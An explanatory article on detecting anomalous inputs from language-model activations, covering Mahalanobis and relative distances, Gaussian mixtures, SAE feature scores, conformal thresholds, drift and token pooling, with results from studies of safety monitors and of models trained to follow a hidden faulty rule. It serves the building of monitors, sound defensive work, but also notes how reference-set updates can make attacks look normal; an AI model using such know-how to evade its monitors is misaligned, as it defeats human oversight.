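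The pattern has exceptions, so the best layer has to be found by testing. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) sorts the 20 Newsgroups posts into topics using a small model, ERNIE-4.5-0.3B. The final layer's purity score, which measures how well the groups match the true topics, was 0.520, slightly higher than the middle layers' 0.501 and 0.512.

### No information beyond the text

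None of this means that activations contain something that is missing from the text. Let $X$ be a text, $H$ its hidden states and $Y$ the label "normal" or "anomalous". The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much, on average, knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The information that $X$ and $H$ together give about $Y$ can be split up in two ways:

$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;H \mid X) = I(Y;H) + I(Y;X \mid H)$$

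The model's weights are fixed, so $X$ determines $H$, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that

$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;X)$$

By the data processing inequality, no calculation on a text can add information about whether it is anomalous. The output probabilities are calculated from the activations $H$, so they cannot contain more of this information than $H$ does. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) makes the same point about predicting whether a model's reasoning will succeed. The best possible predictor that reads only hidden states has an unavoidable error at least as large as that of the best predictor that reads the model's full state.

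The model's weights contribute general knowledge of language, learned from far more text than any reference set contains. A detector working from raw characters would have to learn from the reference set alone that "lawsuit" and "litigation" are related.

It turns out that hidden states lose nothing either, at least in theory. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a decoder-only model almost surely gives different prompts different last-token vectors. A function with this property is injective. The proof has four steps:

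1. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights.
2. A function of this kind is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
3. The researchers construct one setting of the weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. A model with random initial weights therefore keeps the prompts apart.
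4. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot squeeze the distribution of possible weights onto the thin set in a finite number of steps, so the prompts stay apart during training.

The proof requires smooth components. GPT-2 meets the conditions, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms, but OPT does not, because it uses the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also tested real models. They compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion in total, and no two prompts had the same vector in any model or layer they tested. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's hidden states at a single layer, without error.

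*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to next-token probabilities. In principle, then, the last hidden state and the full set of probabilities after the last token each identify the whole prompt, so the advantage of activations cannot come from containing more information than the full output.

### Distance as the advantage

Injectivity guarantees that different texts have different vectors, but not that the difference is useful. A cryptographic hash function also gives practically every text its own code, but the distance between two codes is unrelated to how similar the texts are. Activations help only if texts that differ in relevant ways are far apart relative to normal variation, so that a simple score can measure the difference.

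Suppose that one direction in a middle layer tracks how formal a text is, and that the chatty forum posts in the reference set average 0 along it with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented.

| Text | Surprisal, nats per token | Position along the formality direction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical forum post | 3.5 | 0 |
| Standard legal notice | 2.7 | 8 |
| Forum post full of car part numbers | 5.0 | 0.5 |

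The legal notice is predictable but unusual for the forum, while the post about car parts is hard to predict but normal there. Perplexity incorrectly ranks the post as the most anomalous text and the notice as the least. Distance along the formality direction correctly separates the unusual notice from the normal post. The likelihood ratio might do so too, but it requires a second, fine-tuned model.

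Grammar is a real example of the same separation. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, consider the sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table". It is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. A sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole can be grammatical but much rarer.

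One study trained linear probes on the hidden states of ordinary English sentences and of versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On three English test collections, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than average log-probability did. They also worked on languages absent from their training data. On Swedish sentences, the probe for Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.66 for log-probability. But log-probability was better at detecting grammatical sentences that describe implausible events. It was also better on pairs of Dutch sentences that differ only in the error, perhaps because everything else that affects the probability is then the same for both sentences.

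Wang and colleagues' probes learned from examples of both classes, so they could find the direction that separated them. An anomaly detector has only normal texts and must treat many directions as possibly relevant, which can reduce its accuracy. Suppose activations vary independently in 4,096 directions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in normal text, and the score is the sum of the squared deviations. Normal texts then score 4,096 on average, with a standard deviation of about 90. An anomaly that differs by 5 standard deviations in a single direction adds only 25 to the score on average, and the AUROC is about 0.58. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC above 0.99.

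The sum works much better when an anomaly affects many directions at once. A shift of 1 standard deviation in 400 of the 4,096 directions adds 400 to the score and brings the AUROC above 0.99. A change of domain affects subject, vocabulary and style together, so it probably resembles this case. A single false name in an otherwise ordinary sentence may be closer to the shift in one direction.

### When training collapses a distinction

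Training can also shrink the difference between normal and anomalous text in the activations, which is known as collapse. For example, a network trained only to separate positive from negative film reviews isn't trained to keep film reviews apart from restaurant reviews. At some layer, a positive restaurant review may produce almost the same activations as positive film reviews, and a detector that reads that layer will then classify the restaurant review as normal.

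Collapse can happen even if the mapping is injective, because the two vectors can be very close without being identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. A computer can distinguish two prompts at either distance, but a detector can't use the difference if normal texts routinely differ by much more in the same direction.

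Information bottleneck theory even treats collapse as desirable, because it defines an ideal representation as one that keeps only what is relevant to the task. Fedzechkina and colleagues give reasons to expect less collapse in large language models. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which makes information harder to discard. General-purpose models also have to support many different tasks. Predicting text of every kind makes most distinctions between texts useful at some point.

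Fine-tuning on a narrow task weakens that protection. Liu and colleagues found that as LLaMA models were fine-tuned, they became more accurate at classifying normal texts but worse at detecting OOD text. The decline was smaller when the model learned to write out the class name than when it learned through an added classifier. Writing the name is closer to the model's original training, which may help preserve distinctions that the new task does not need.

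A detector can also miss a distinction that is present in the model's activations. Shaheen and Mendelson tested their features on CLINC150, a collection of user requests with 150 narrow intents. Many different intents activated overlapping sets of features, and detection with the smaller Gemma 2 model deteriorated sharply. They attribute this to the features being too coarse. The original activations may still separate the intents.

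A probe's failure to find a distinction in a model's activations is weak evidence that the distinction is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites experiments by Nadaf (2026) on 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, a vector changed the model's output even though three decoding methods had failed to read the answer from it.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model may keep distinctions that do not matter to the person running the detector. For this reason, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes harmless conversations translated into Swahili among its tests of safety monitors.

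## How are activations turned into an anomaly score and an alarm?

Building an activation-based detector takes four steps:

1. Run every reference text through the language model and save one vector per text, such as the last token's vector at a middle layer.
2. Fit a description of these vectors, such as their mean and spread.
3. Run each new text through the same model, take its vector from the same place, and compute a score for its distance from the description.
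4. Choose a threshold using normal texts that played no part in step 2.

None of the steps changes the language model's weights.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the mean of the reference vectors. It works poorly because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, both with a mean of 0, and their standard deviations are 10 and 1. Normal texts are often as far out as (10, 0) but very rarely as far out as (0, 5), which is five standard deviations from the mean. The straight-line distance still gives (10, 0) the higher score, 10 versus 5.

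The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation relative to the usual spread. Its square is

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

where $z$ is the new text's vector and $\mu$ is the mean of the reference vectors. $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and a measure of how each pair of coordinates varies together. In the example the two coordinates vary independently, so the formula simply divides each squared deviation by its variance. The point (10, 0) scores 100/100 = 1 and the point (0, 5) scores 25/1 = 25.

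The matrix also accounts for correlation. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.2 for (2, 2), which follows this pattern, and 80 for (2, −2), which breaks it.

Some papers use the squared distance $D^2$ as the score and others use $D$, which ranks texts in the same order. If normal vectors follow a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), $D^2$ averages $d$, the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a normal text would therefore have a distance of about 64. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100 for their safety monitors.

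The Gaussian also links this distance to likelihood. As Ren and colleagues note in their work on summarisers and translation models, the negative log-likelihood of a vector under a Gaussian is

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}D^2(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every text, so ranking texts by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable their vectors are under the fitted Gaussian.

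### Too few texts for the covariance matrix

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the reference set has 500 texts, their vectors span at most 499 directions after we subtract the mean. In the remaining directions, at least 3,597 of them, the estimated variance is zero. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined because it divides by the variance in each direction.

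With more texts than dimensions, the matrix can be inverted, but it may still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 4,096 directions and the reference set has 10,000 texts. The estimated variances then range from about 0.13 to 2.7 by chance, and the low estimates inflate the distances of new texts. The reference texts have an average squared distance of 4,096, while new normal texts average about 6,900. A threshold based on the texts used for fitting would flag almost every new normal text, so step 4 needs texts that were not used for fitting.

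There are three common repairs. Shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ with a much simpler one:

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\, v I$$

Here $v$ is the average variance over all directions, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. With $v = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, an estimated variance of 0 becomes 0.1 and one of 8 becomes 7.3. The Ledoit–Wolf method (2004) uses the reference vectors to calculate the $\rho$ that should bring the mixture closest to the true matrix. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler variant that adds a small constant to every variance. Shrinkage works poorly if the true variances differ enormously, because the added amount can then be much larger than the true variance in directions where normal text barely varies. This can hide small deviations in those directions,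 which may be the clearest sign of an anomaly.

A diagonal covariance keeps only the variance of each coordinate, which reduces 8.4 million entries to 4,096. It assumes the coordinates are uncorrelated. In the correlated example above, it gives (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same squared distance of 8, so the distance does not separate the point that breaks the correlation from the one that follows it.

Projection keeps only the directions in which the reference texts vary. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) projected the vectors for one of their scores because they had fewer texts than dimensions. They also tried a Mahalanobis distance that used only the directions of greatest variance. Projection misses anomalies that differ from normal text only in the discarded directions.

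### Subtracting the distance to ordinary text

Even with a perfect covariance matrix, thousands of irrelevant directions can contribute so much to the Mahalanobis distance that they hide differences in the few useful ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes. The anomalies were photographs from CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The two collections differed in the 120 directions of greatest variance but were about equally far from the mean in the remaining directions. These made up much of the distance, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

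Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a broader background set:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = D^2_{\text{ref}}(z) - D^2_{\text{bg}}(z)$$

In the image experiment, Ren and colleagues measured the reference distance to the nearest class and the background distance to all the training images together. The AUROC rose to 0.81. Text collections often have no classes, so for their summariser they used BBC articles as the reference set and C4, a large collection of web pages, as the background.

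Suppose the reference set has a variance of 1 in both dimensions, the background text has variances of 25 and 1, and both means are zero. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have a squared reference distance of 16. Subtracting their squared background distances, 0.64 and 16, gives relative distances of 15.4 and 0. Only (4, 0) now counts as anomalous, because it deviates in the dimension where the background text varies more than the reference set.

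This is a likelihood ratio computed on activations. Subtracting one Gaussian log-likelihood from the other gives

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{bg}}(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}(z) + \text{constant}$$

The background Gaussian serves the same purpose as the general language model in the ratio of text probabilities, and it has the same weakness. Gibberish can be far from both the reference set and the background, so the two distances may cancel, as the two models' surprisals did for the misspelt spam.

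The evidence for the relative distance is good but mixed. When the BBC summariser read CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 0.65 with the plain distance and 0.83 with the relative one. For legal texts given to a translation model, the relative distance lowered the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.39. Ren and colleagues suggest this happened because the legal texts shared many words with the reference set. They also tested BERT on user requests outside a set of known intents. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92 before BERT was fine-tuned on those intents, but both distances reached 0.98 afterwards. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant variation. In preliminary tests on fine-tuned decoder-only models, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified relative distance did much worse than the plain one.

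### Length and direction

Nearly all vectors drawn from a Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each have a length between 62 and 66. If the lengths of real activations vary much more than this, a Gaussian describes them badly. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) attributes the uneven performance of Mahalanobis distance across image models to such variation. Scaling every vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussian improved detection consistently across 44 models.

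Cosine distance ignores length altogether. It depends only on the angle between the new vector and the reference mean:

$$s(z) = 1 - \frac{z \cdot \mu}{\|z\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

Cosine distance needs no covariance matrix, so it works with a small reference set. It assumes that direction carries the useful information and that all directions matter equally. It works poorly when all texts share one very large component. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −8) have a cosine distance of only 0.004, even though their second coordinates are very different. Subtracting the reference mean from every vector removes the shared component. The mean of the reference vectors is then zero and has no direction, so the detector has to compare a new vector with individual reference texts rather than with the mean.

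### When normal text forms several clusters

A single Gaussian assumes that normal texts gather around one centre. Suppose a company's normal traffic is half legal questions and half programming questions, which form clusters centred at −5 and +5 along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. A typical legal question has a squared distance of 25/26, or about 0.96. An anomaly at 0, between the clusters, has a squared distance of 0 and so looks more normal than any real question.

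Darrin and colleagues observed several clusters in the hidden states of translation models and gave this as the main drawback of Mahalanobis distance for text generation. If the reference texts have class labels, the detector can fit one mean per class and use the distance to the nearest. A Gaussian mixture does without labels. It fits several Gaussians at once, with weights $\pi_c$, and uses the negative log-likelihood as its score:

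$$s(z) = -\log \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Each cluster contains only part of the reference set, so there are even fewer texts for estimating its covariance. Chen and colleagues therefore had good reason to use diagonal covariances in their mixture. The number of clusters also matters, since too few leave empty space inside a cluster and too many leave some clusters with hardly any texts.

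Nearest-neighbour scores assume no particular shape for the distribution of reference vectors. The detector stores all of these vectors and scores a new one by its distance to the $k$-th closest, with $k$ perhaps 10. At four bytes per number, storing 200,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers takes 3.3 gigabytes, compared with 67 megabytes for a full covariance matrix.

High dimensions are a more serious problem. If activations varied independently in 4,096 directions with a variance of 1, nearly every pair of texts would be 88 to 93 units apart, so a text's nearest neighbour would be little closer than a random text. Real activations have more structure. When Chen and colleagues rewrote LLaMA3-8B's activations as 16,384 sparse autoencoder features, 72 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in normal text, which helps explain why distances are still informative.

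Clusters of different densities can also mislead a nearest-neighbour score. Suppose legal notices are about 1 unit apart and forum posts about 10. An odd text 5 units from the nearest legal notices scores 5, while an ordinary forum post scores 10. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing a text's surroundings with those of its neighbours. In simplified form, let $\rho(z)$ be 1 divided by the average distance from $z$ to its $k$ nearest reference vectors, which form the set $N_k(z)$. Then

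$$\mathrm{LOF}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z_i \in N_k(z)} \frac{\rho(z_i)}{\rho(z)}$$

The odd text now scores about 5 and the forum post about 1. LOF can still miss anomalies if the reference set accidentally contains a tight group of more than $k$ similar ones, because the nearest neighbors of each one, and of any new text like them, are then in that group, which keeps their scores low.

Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer some prompts correctly and others by a faulty rule, then compared how well LOF and Mahalanobis distance detected the faulty answers. LOF was slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.85 against 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 against 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, so both tended to succeed and fail on the same ones. At least in these experiments, the choice of method mattered less than whether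 the activations separated correct answers from faulty ones.

### Learned boundaries

One-class methods learn a boundary around the normal texts instead of describing how they are distributed. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) scores a text by its similarity to selected reference vectors $z_i$:

$$s(z) = b - \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\gamma \|z - z_i\|^2\right)$$

Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$. The user sets a limit on the share of reference texts that may fall outside the boundary, and a number $\gamma$ that controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance. If $\gamma$ is too large, the boundary closes tightly around each reference text, and new normal texts fall outside it. If $\gamma$ is too small, the boundary encloses a single smooth region that can include anomalies. The right value is hard to determine without examples of anomalies.

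Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a small neural network to map all normal texts close to a single point. The danger is that the network could learn to map every text there, including anomalies.

Chen and colleagues compared how well these rules detect harmful requests, toxic language and attempts to bypass safety training. The averages below cover five models with at least 8 billion parameters and are either theirs or derived from their figures.

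| Scoring rule | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Masked distance on SAE features | 0.90 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 |
| One-class SVM | 0.86 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.49 |

Deep SVDD did no better than guessing, while Mahalanobis distance nearly matched the best methods. Methods with similar AUROCs can still perform very differently at a usable threshold. On GPT-oss-20B, at a 5% false positive rate, the Gaussian mixture caught 73% of the unsafe texts and Mahalanobis distance caught 42%. On LLaMA3-8B, Mahalanobis distance caught slightly more, 41% against the mixture's 38%.

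### Counting unfamiliar features

Johnston and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compute a simple score. They recorded which SAE features were active on at least one reference text, then counted how many other features were active on each new text. If the reference texts are contracts and none of them activates a feature for cooking ingredients, a recipe that activates it will score at least 1. An operator can also look up which features caused the alarm.

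The count relies on anomalies activating new features and on the reference set being large enough to activate the normal ones. Suppose 5,000 features are each active in one normal text out of 1,000. A reference set of 500 texts will miss about 3,000 of them, so an ordinary new text will activate about three unfamiliar features on average. With 5,000 reference texts, the average falls to 0.03. But a very large reference set may activate nearly every feature, leaving few new ones for anomalies to activate. The count also misses anomalies that combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as Mahalanobis distance on the original activations.

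The masked distance in the table above takes almost the opposite approach. It groups the reference texts into clusters, keeps only the features that are most often active in normal text, and adds up the differences from the nearest cluster's centre, so a feature that is never active in the reference set has no effect on the score. Both approaches can work because an unusual text may lack common features as well as contain rare ones.

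Other rules look for a group of activations that are jointly unusual (subset scanning) or measure how a vector changes from one layer to the next.

### Setting the threshold

A Mahalanobis distance of 80 means little by itself. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a way to turn any score into a false alarm rate. The builder sets aside $n$ normal texts for calibration, fits the scoring rule on the others, and then scores the calibration texts to get $s_1, \ldots, s_n$. For a new text $x$, the conformal p-value is

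$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If two of 99 calibration texts score at least as high as the new text, $p$ = 3/100, or 3%. To allow false alarms on 1% of normal texts, the detector flags a text when $p$ is 1% or less.

The rule works because, if the new text is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration texts, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The value of $p$ is at most $k/(n+1)$ only if the new score is among the $k$ highest, which happens with probability $k/(n+1)$, or less if there are ties. This holds even if the activations aren't Gaussian or the score is bad at detecting anomalies. A random score would also flag 1% of normal texts, but it would catch only 1% of anomalies.

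With $n$ calibration texts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. A threshold of 1% therefore needs at least 99 texts, and with 50 the detector would never raise an alarm.

More than 99 calibration texts are advisable because the 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows in experiments that an "unlucky" set can give systematically wrong results. With 99 texts, there is a 14% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 2%. With 999 texts, the chance is under 1%. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe corrections that make the guarantee hold for most individual calibration sets, but the detector then catches fewer anomalies.

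When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false alarm rate of 1%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level $\alpha$. It sorts the p-values of $m$ texts from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ texts. The procedure needs a large calibration set if anomalies are rare. Flagging a single text out of 1,000 with $\alpha$ = 10% requires a p-value of 0.01% or less, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration texts.

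Even when the overall false-alarm rate is acceptable, the rate for particular users can be much higher. Chen and colleagues set a single threshold for LLaMA3-8B that flagged 5% of safe texts, then examined the 98 clusters with at least ten safe texts each. The threshold flagged no safe texts in 71 of these clusters and more than half in 7. If each cluster corresponds to a topic, people who ask about certain topics would face frequent false alarms. Calibrating each cluster separately would even out the rates, but a 1% false-alarm rate would then require at least 99 calibration texts per cluster.

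### When normal text drifts

All these guarantees depend on new normal texts resembling the calibration texts. When a product launches in another country or gains a new feature, its normal traffic changes, and the false alarm rate can rise far above the chosen level. With thresholds set to flag 5% of familiar safe texts, Chen and colleagues' masked SAE distance flagged 12% to 92% of harmless texts from two new sources, depending on the model.

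When only the proportions of familiar kinds of text change, reweighting the calibration texts can restore the false-alarm rate. Suppose refund requests grow from 10% to 40% of normal traffic. Each refund request in the calibration set then gets a weight of 4, each other text gets a weight of 0.67, and the p-value uses these weights instead of a simple count. Reweighting requires overlap between old and new traffic, as Hennhöfer and colleagues stress, so it cannot help with a language that is absent from the calibration set.

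An operator can watch for drift by combining the p-values over time. For normal traffic, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but drift usually produces too many small ones. One method starts with $M = 1$ and multiplies it by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ after each text. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies $M$ by 0.71, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The average multiplier for normal traffic is 1, so the chance that $M$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Starting from 1, a single odd text is not enough to raise $M$ to 100, but three p-values of 0.01 in a row are. The 1% bound is only approximate when all the p-values come from one fixed calibration set.

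Once drift is confirmed as harmless, adding a few of the new texts to the reference set can remove most of the false alarms. Feng and colleagues combined a safety classifier with Mahalanobis distance and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The combined detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, but only 7.6% after they added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set.

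The covariance formula suggests why so few texts can have such a large effect. If 20 out of $N$ reference texts lie a distance $a$ from the rest in some direction, they add about $20a^2/N$ to the variance in that direction. For a new text at the same place, that direction then contributes at most about $a^2 / (20a^2/N) = N/20$ to the squared Mahalanobis distance, however large $a$ is. With 10,000 reference texts, this limit is 500, whereas without those 20 texts there would be no limit.

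By the same arithmetic, if the drift comes from a new kind of attack and 20 examples are added to the reference set, later attacks of that kind may look normal. $M$ can rise because of either an attack or a new group of customers, so someone has to read the flagged texts before adding them.

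## Which layer and which tokens should be read?

A 32-layer model computes 6,400 hidden states for a 200-token text, but most of the scores described above need one vector per text. The builder has to choose a layer, then either use one token's hidden state or combine those of several tokens, which is called pooling.

### The last token or the mean

The two usual choices are the last token's vector and the mean of all the tokens' vectors. Each vector can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. The falsehood in "Surrey is a city in Kenya." can therefore affect only the last two of the seven vectors. If it shifts both by 3 units in the same direction, the mean shifts by only about 0.86 units. Averaging also reduces the normal variation between texts, but it may reduce that variation less than it reduces the shift, because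 tokens in one text share a subject and style.

The drawback of the last token is that training shapes its vector to predict what follows. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes how a token's vector in OPT starts as a representation of the current token and gradually becomes a representation of the next one. Some feed-forward units speed up this change. One unit in OPT-66B responds to the word "weather" by pushing the vector towards likely next words, such as "patterns" and "conditions", and away from "weather" itself. The last token's vector may therefore reflect little more than the final punctuation mark in an early layer, and mostly how the next sentence could begin in a late layer. Training also does not require this vector to summarise the text, since later tokens can attend to earlier ones directly.

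Averaging activations over the text cancels much of the variation between tokens and keeps what they share. The mean should therefore be suited to detecting a change of subject or style, and the last token's activation to detecting a fault that depends on the whole text.

The evidence slightly favours reading the last token over taking the mean across tokens. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) compared the two on 12 datasets, using ten detection methods and nine models adapted from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Averaging its figures gives an AUROC of 0.75 for the last token and 0.73 for the mean, and the last token was ahead for six of the nine models. The gap was much larger in some individual results. For spam text messages, one version of Llama 2 reached 0.91 with the last token and 0.79 with the mean. For one set of encyclopedia entries, a version of Llama 3 reached 0.95 with the mean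 but only 0.75 with the last token. A mean weighted towards later tokens performed much like the plain mean. These results may not carry over to ordinary decoder-only models, because the adaptation method, LLM2Vec, removes the causal mask and trains the models further.

### How averaging hides an anomaly

Averaging a text's token vectors can fail completely even when every token is informative. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts in which each token has a vector of two numbers. Each normal text has one vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each abnormal text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No abnormal token is close to any normal token, but every text has a mean near (0, 0), so no score based on the mean can separate normal texts from abnormal ones.

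Their remedy, attention pooling, starts from another way of writing the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2(\bar z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(w_j \cdot \bar z - w_j \cdot \mu\right)^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the text's mean vector, and each $w_j$ is a direction divided by the standard deviation of normal texts along it. The distance thus consists of $d$ separate comparisons, all using the same mean. Attention pooling gives each comparison its own weighted average:

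1. For a learned vector $w$, called a query, compute the match $w \cdot z_s$ with every token vector $z_s$ in the text.
2. Convert the matches into weights that sum to one, $p_s = e^{\beta w \cdot z_s} / \sum_r e^{\beta w \cdot z_r}$. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the best matches dominate.
3. Average the matches using these weights.
4. Do the same for all the tokens of all the reference texts together, which gives the normal value for this query.
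5. Square the difference between the two values, and add up the squares over all queries.

With the query (1, 1) and $\beta = 1$, the toy example works out as follows.

| Text | Token vectors | Matches | Weights | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2 and −2 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 1.93 |
| Abnormal | (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

The normal value is also 1.93, so the normal text scores 0 and the abnormal one scores 3.7. With $\beta = 0$, every token gets the same weight and both texts score 0.

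The queries are learned from normal texts alone, and the language model does not change. Training minimises the average score of normal texts minus $\sum_j \log \|w_j\|^2$. Without the second term, training could shrink every query to zero, which would give all texts a score of zero.

Hofmann and colleagues tested attention pooling on PEGASUS, a summariser fine-tuned on the XSUM collection of news articles. PEGASUS is an encoder-decoder, so one part reads the whole input without a causal mask and another writes the summary. The anomalies were Reddit posts, casual dialogues and articles from two other news collections. On the input vectors, attention pooling had an average AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 88.4% for Mahalanobis distance on the mean. At a threshold that kept 95% of normal texts, attention pooling wrongly accepted 4.67% of the anomalies, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 39.69%.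 Most of the gain came from the news collections. On the dialogues, both methods had AUROCs of 99.8%.

Pooling accounts for most of this improvement. Setting $\beta$ to 0 lowered the average AUROC to 84%, while values from 0.25 to 2 all gave between 95% and 99%.

The paper's appendix also contains a test on a decoder-only model, Pythia-160M. The reference set was the Pile, the broad collection of text the model was trained on, and the anomalies were 4chan posts, tweets, company reports, clinical notes and articles about long Covid.

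| Score on Pythia-160M | Average AUROC | Anomalies accepted when keeping 95% of normal texts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.87 | 56% |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 59% |
| Mahalanobis distance on the mean | 0.68 | 76% |

Activations did better or worse than perplexity depending on how they were pooled. On 4chan posts, the mean-pooled distance had an AUROC of 0.35, worse than guessing, while attention pooling reached 0.88 but still accepted more than half of the anomalies at the 95% threshold. Pythia-160M is a very small model, so the result needs repeating on larger ones. The attention weights also do not reliably locate the problem. Hofmann and colleagues examined several flagged outputs of the summariser and found it hard to trace the problem to particular tokens.

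### Vectors in a narrow cone

Activations in decoder-only models have some peculiarities that can distort distances, whichever tokens the detector uses. One is that the vectors may crowd into a narrow cone, which is called anisotropy. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the cosine similarity between random words in the 12-layer GPT-2. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, so cosine distances in the last layer would be close to zero for nearly every pair of words.

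Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average similarity of random words in each layer. That makes layers comparable, but subtracting a constant from every score does not change how a detector ranks texts. A detector instead needs to subtract the mean vector before computing cosine distance, as already described. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that a high average cosine largely reflects a mean far from zero. Once the mean is zero, the average cosine indicates no cone, whatever the shape of the data.

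Later work suggests that the cone is not a general property of decoder-only models. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) finds it much more pronounced in GPT-2 than in BERT. But *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) finds it only in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, not in the two larger ones. Liu, Zhan and colleagues report that LLaMA's vectors are also spread evenly.

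In the small GPT-2, a few dimensions cause most of the effect. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls them rogue dimensions. In the last layer, one of the 768 dimensions accounted for 76% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens, and three accounted for 97%. Similarities computed without those three explained only 23% of the variation in the original similarities. Euclidean distance had the same problem. Yet setting these dimensions to zero in the last layer hardly changed GPT-2's predictions. Their values depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text, which is rarely what an anomaly detector should measure.

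The remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting word similarities matched human judgements, and standardising worked best. Subtracting the mean alone did not help much in GPT-2's last layer, because the rogue dimensions also vary widely.

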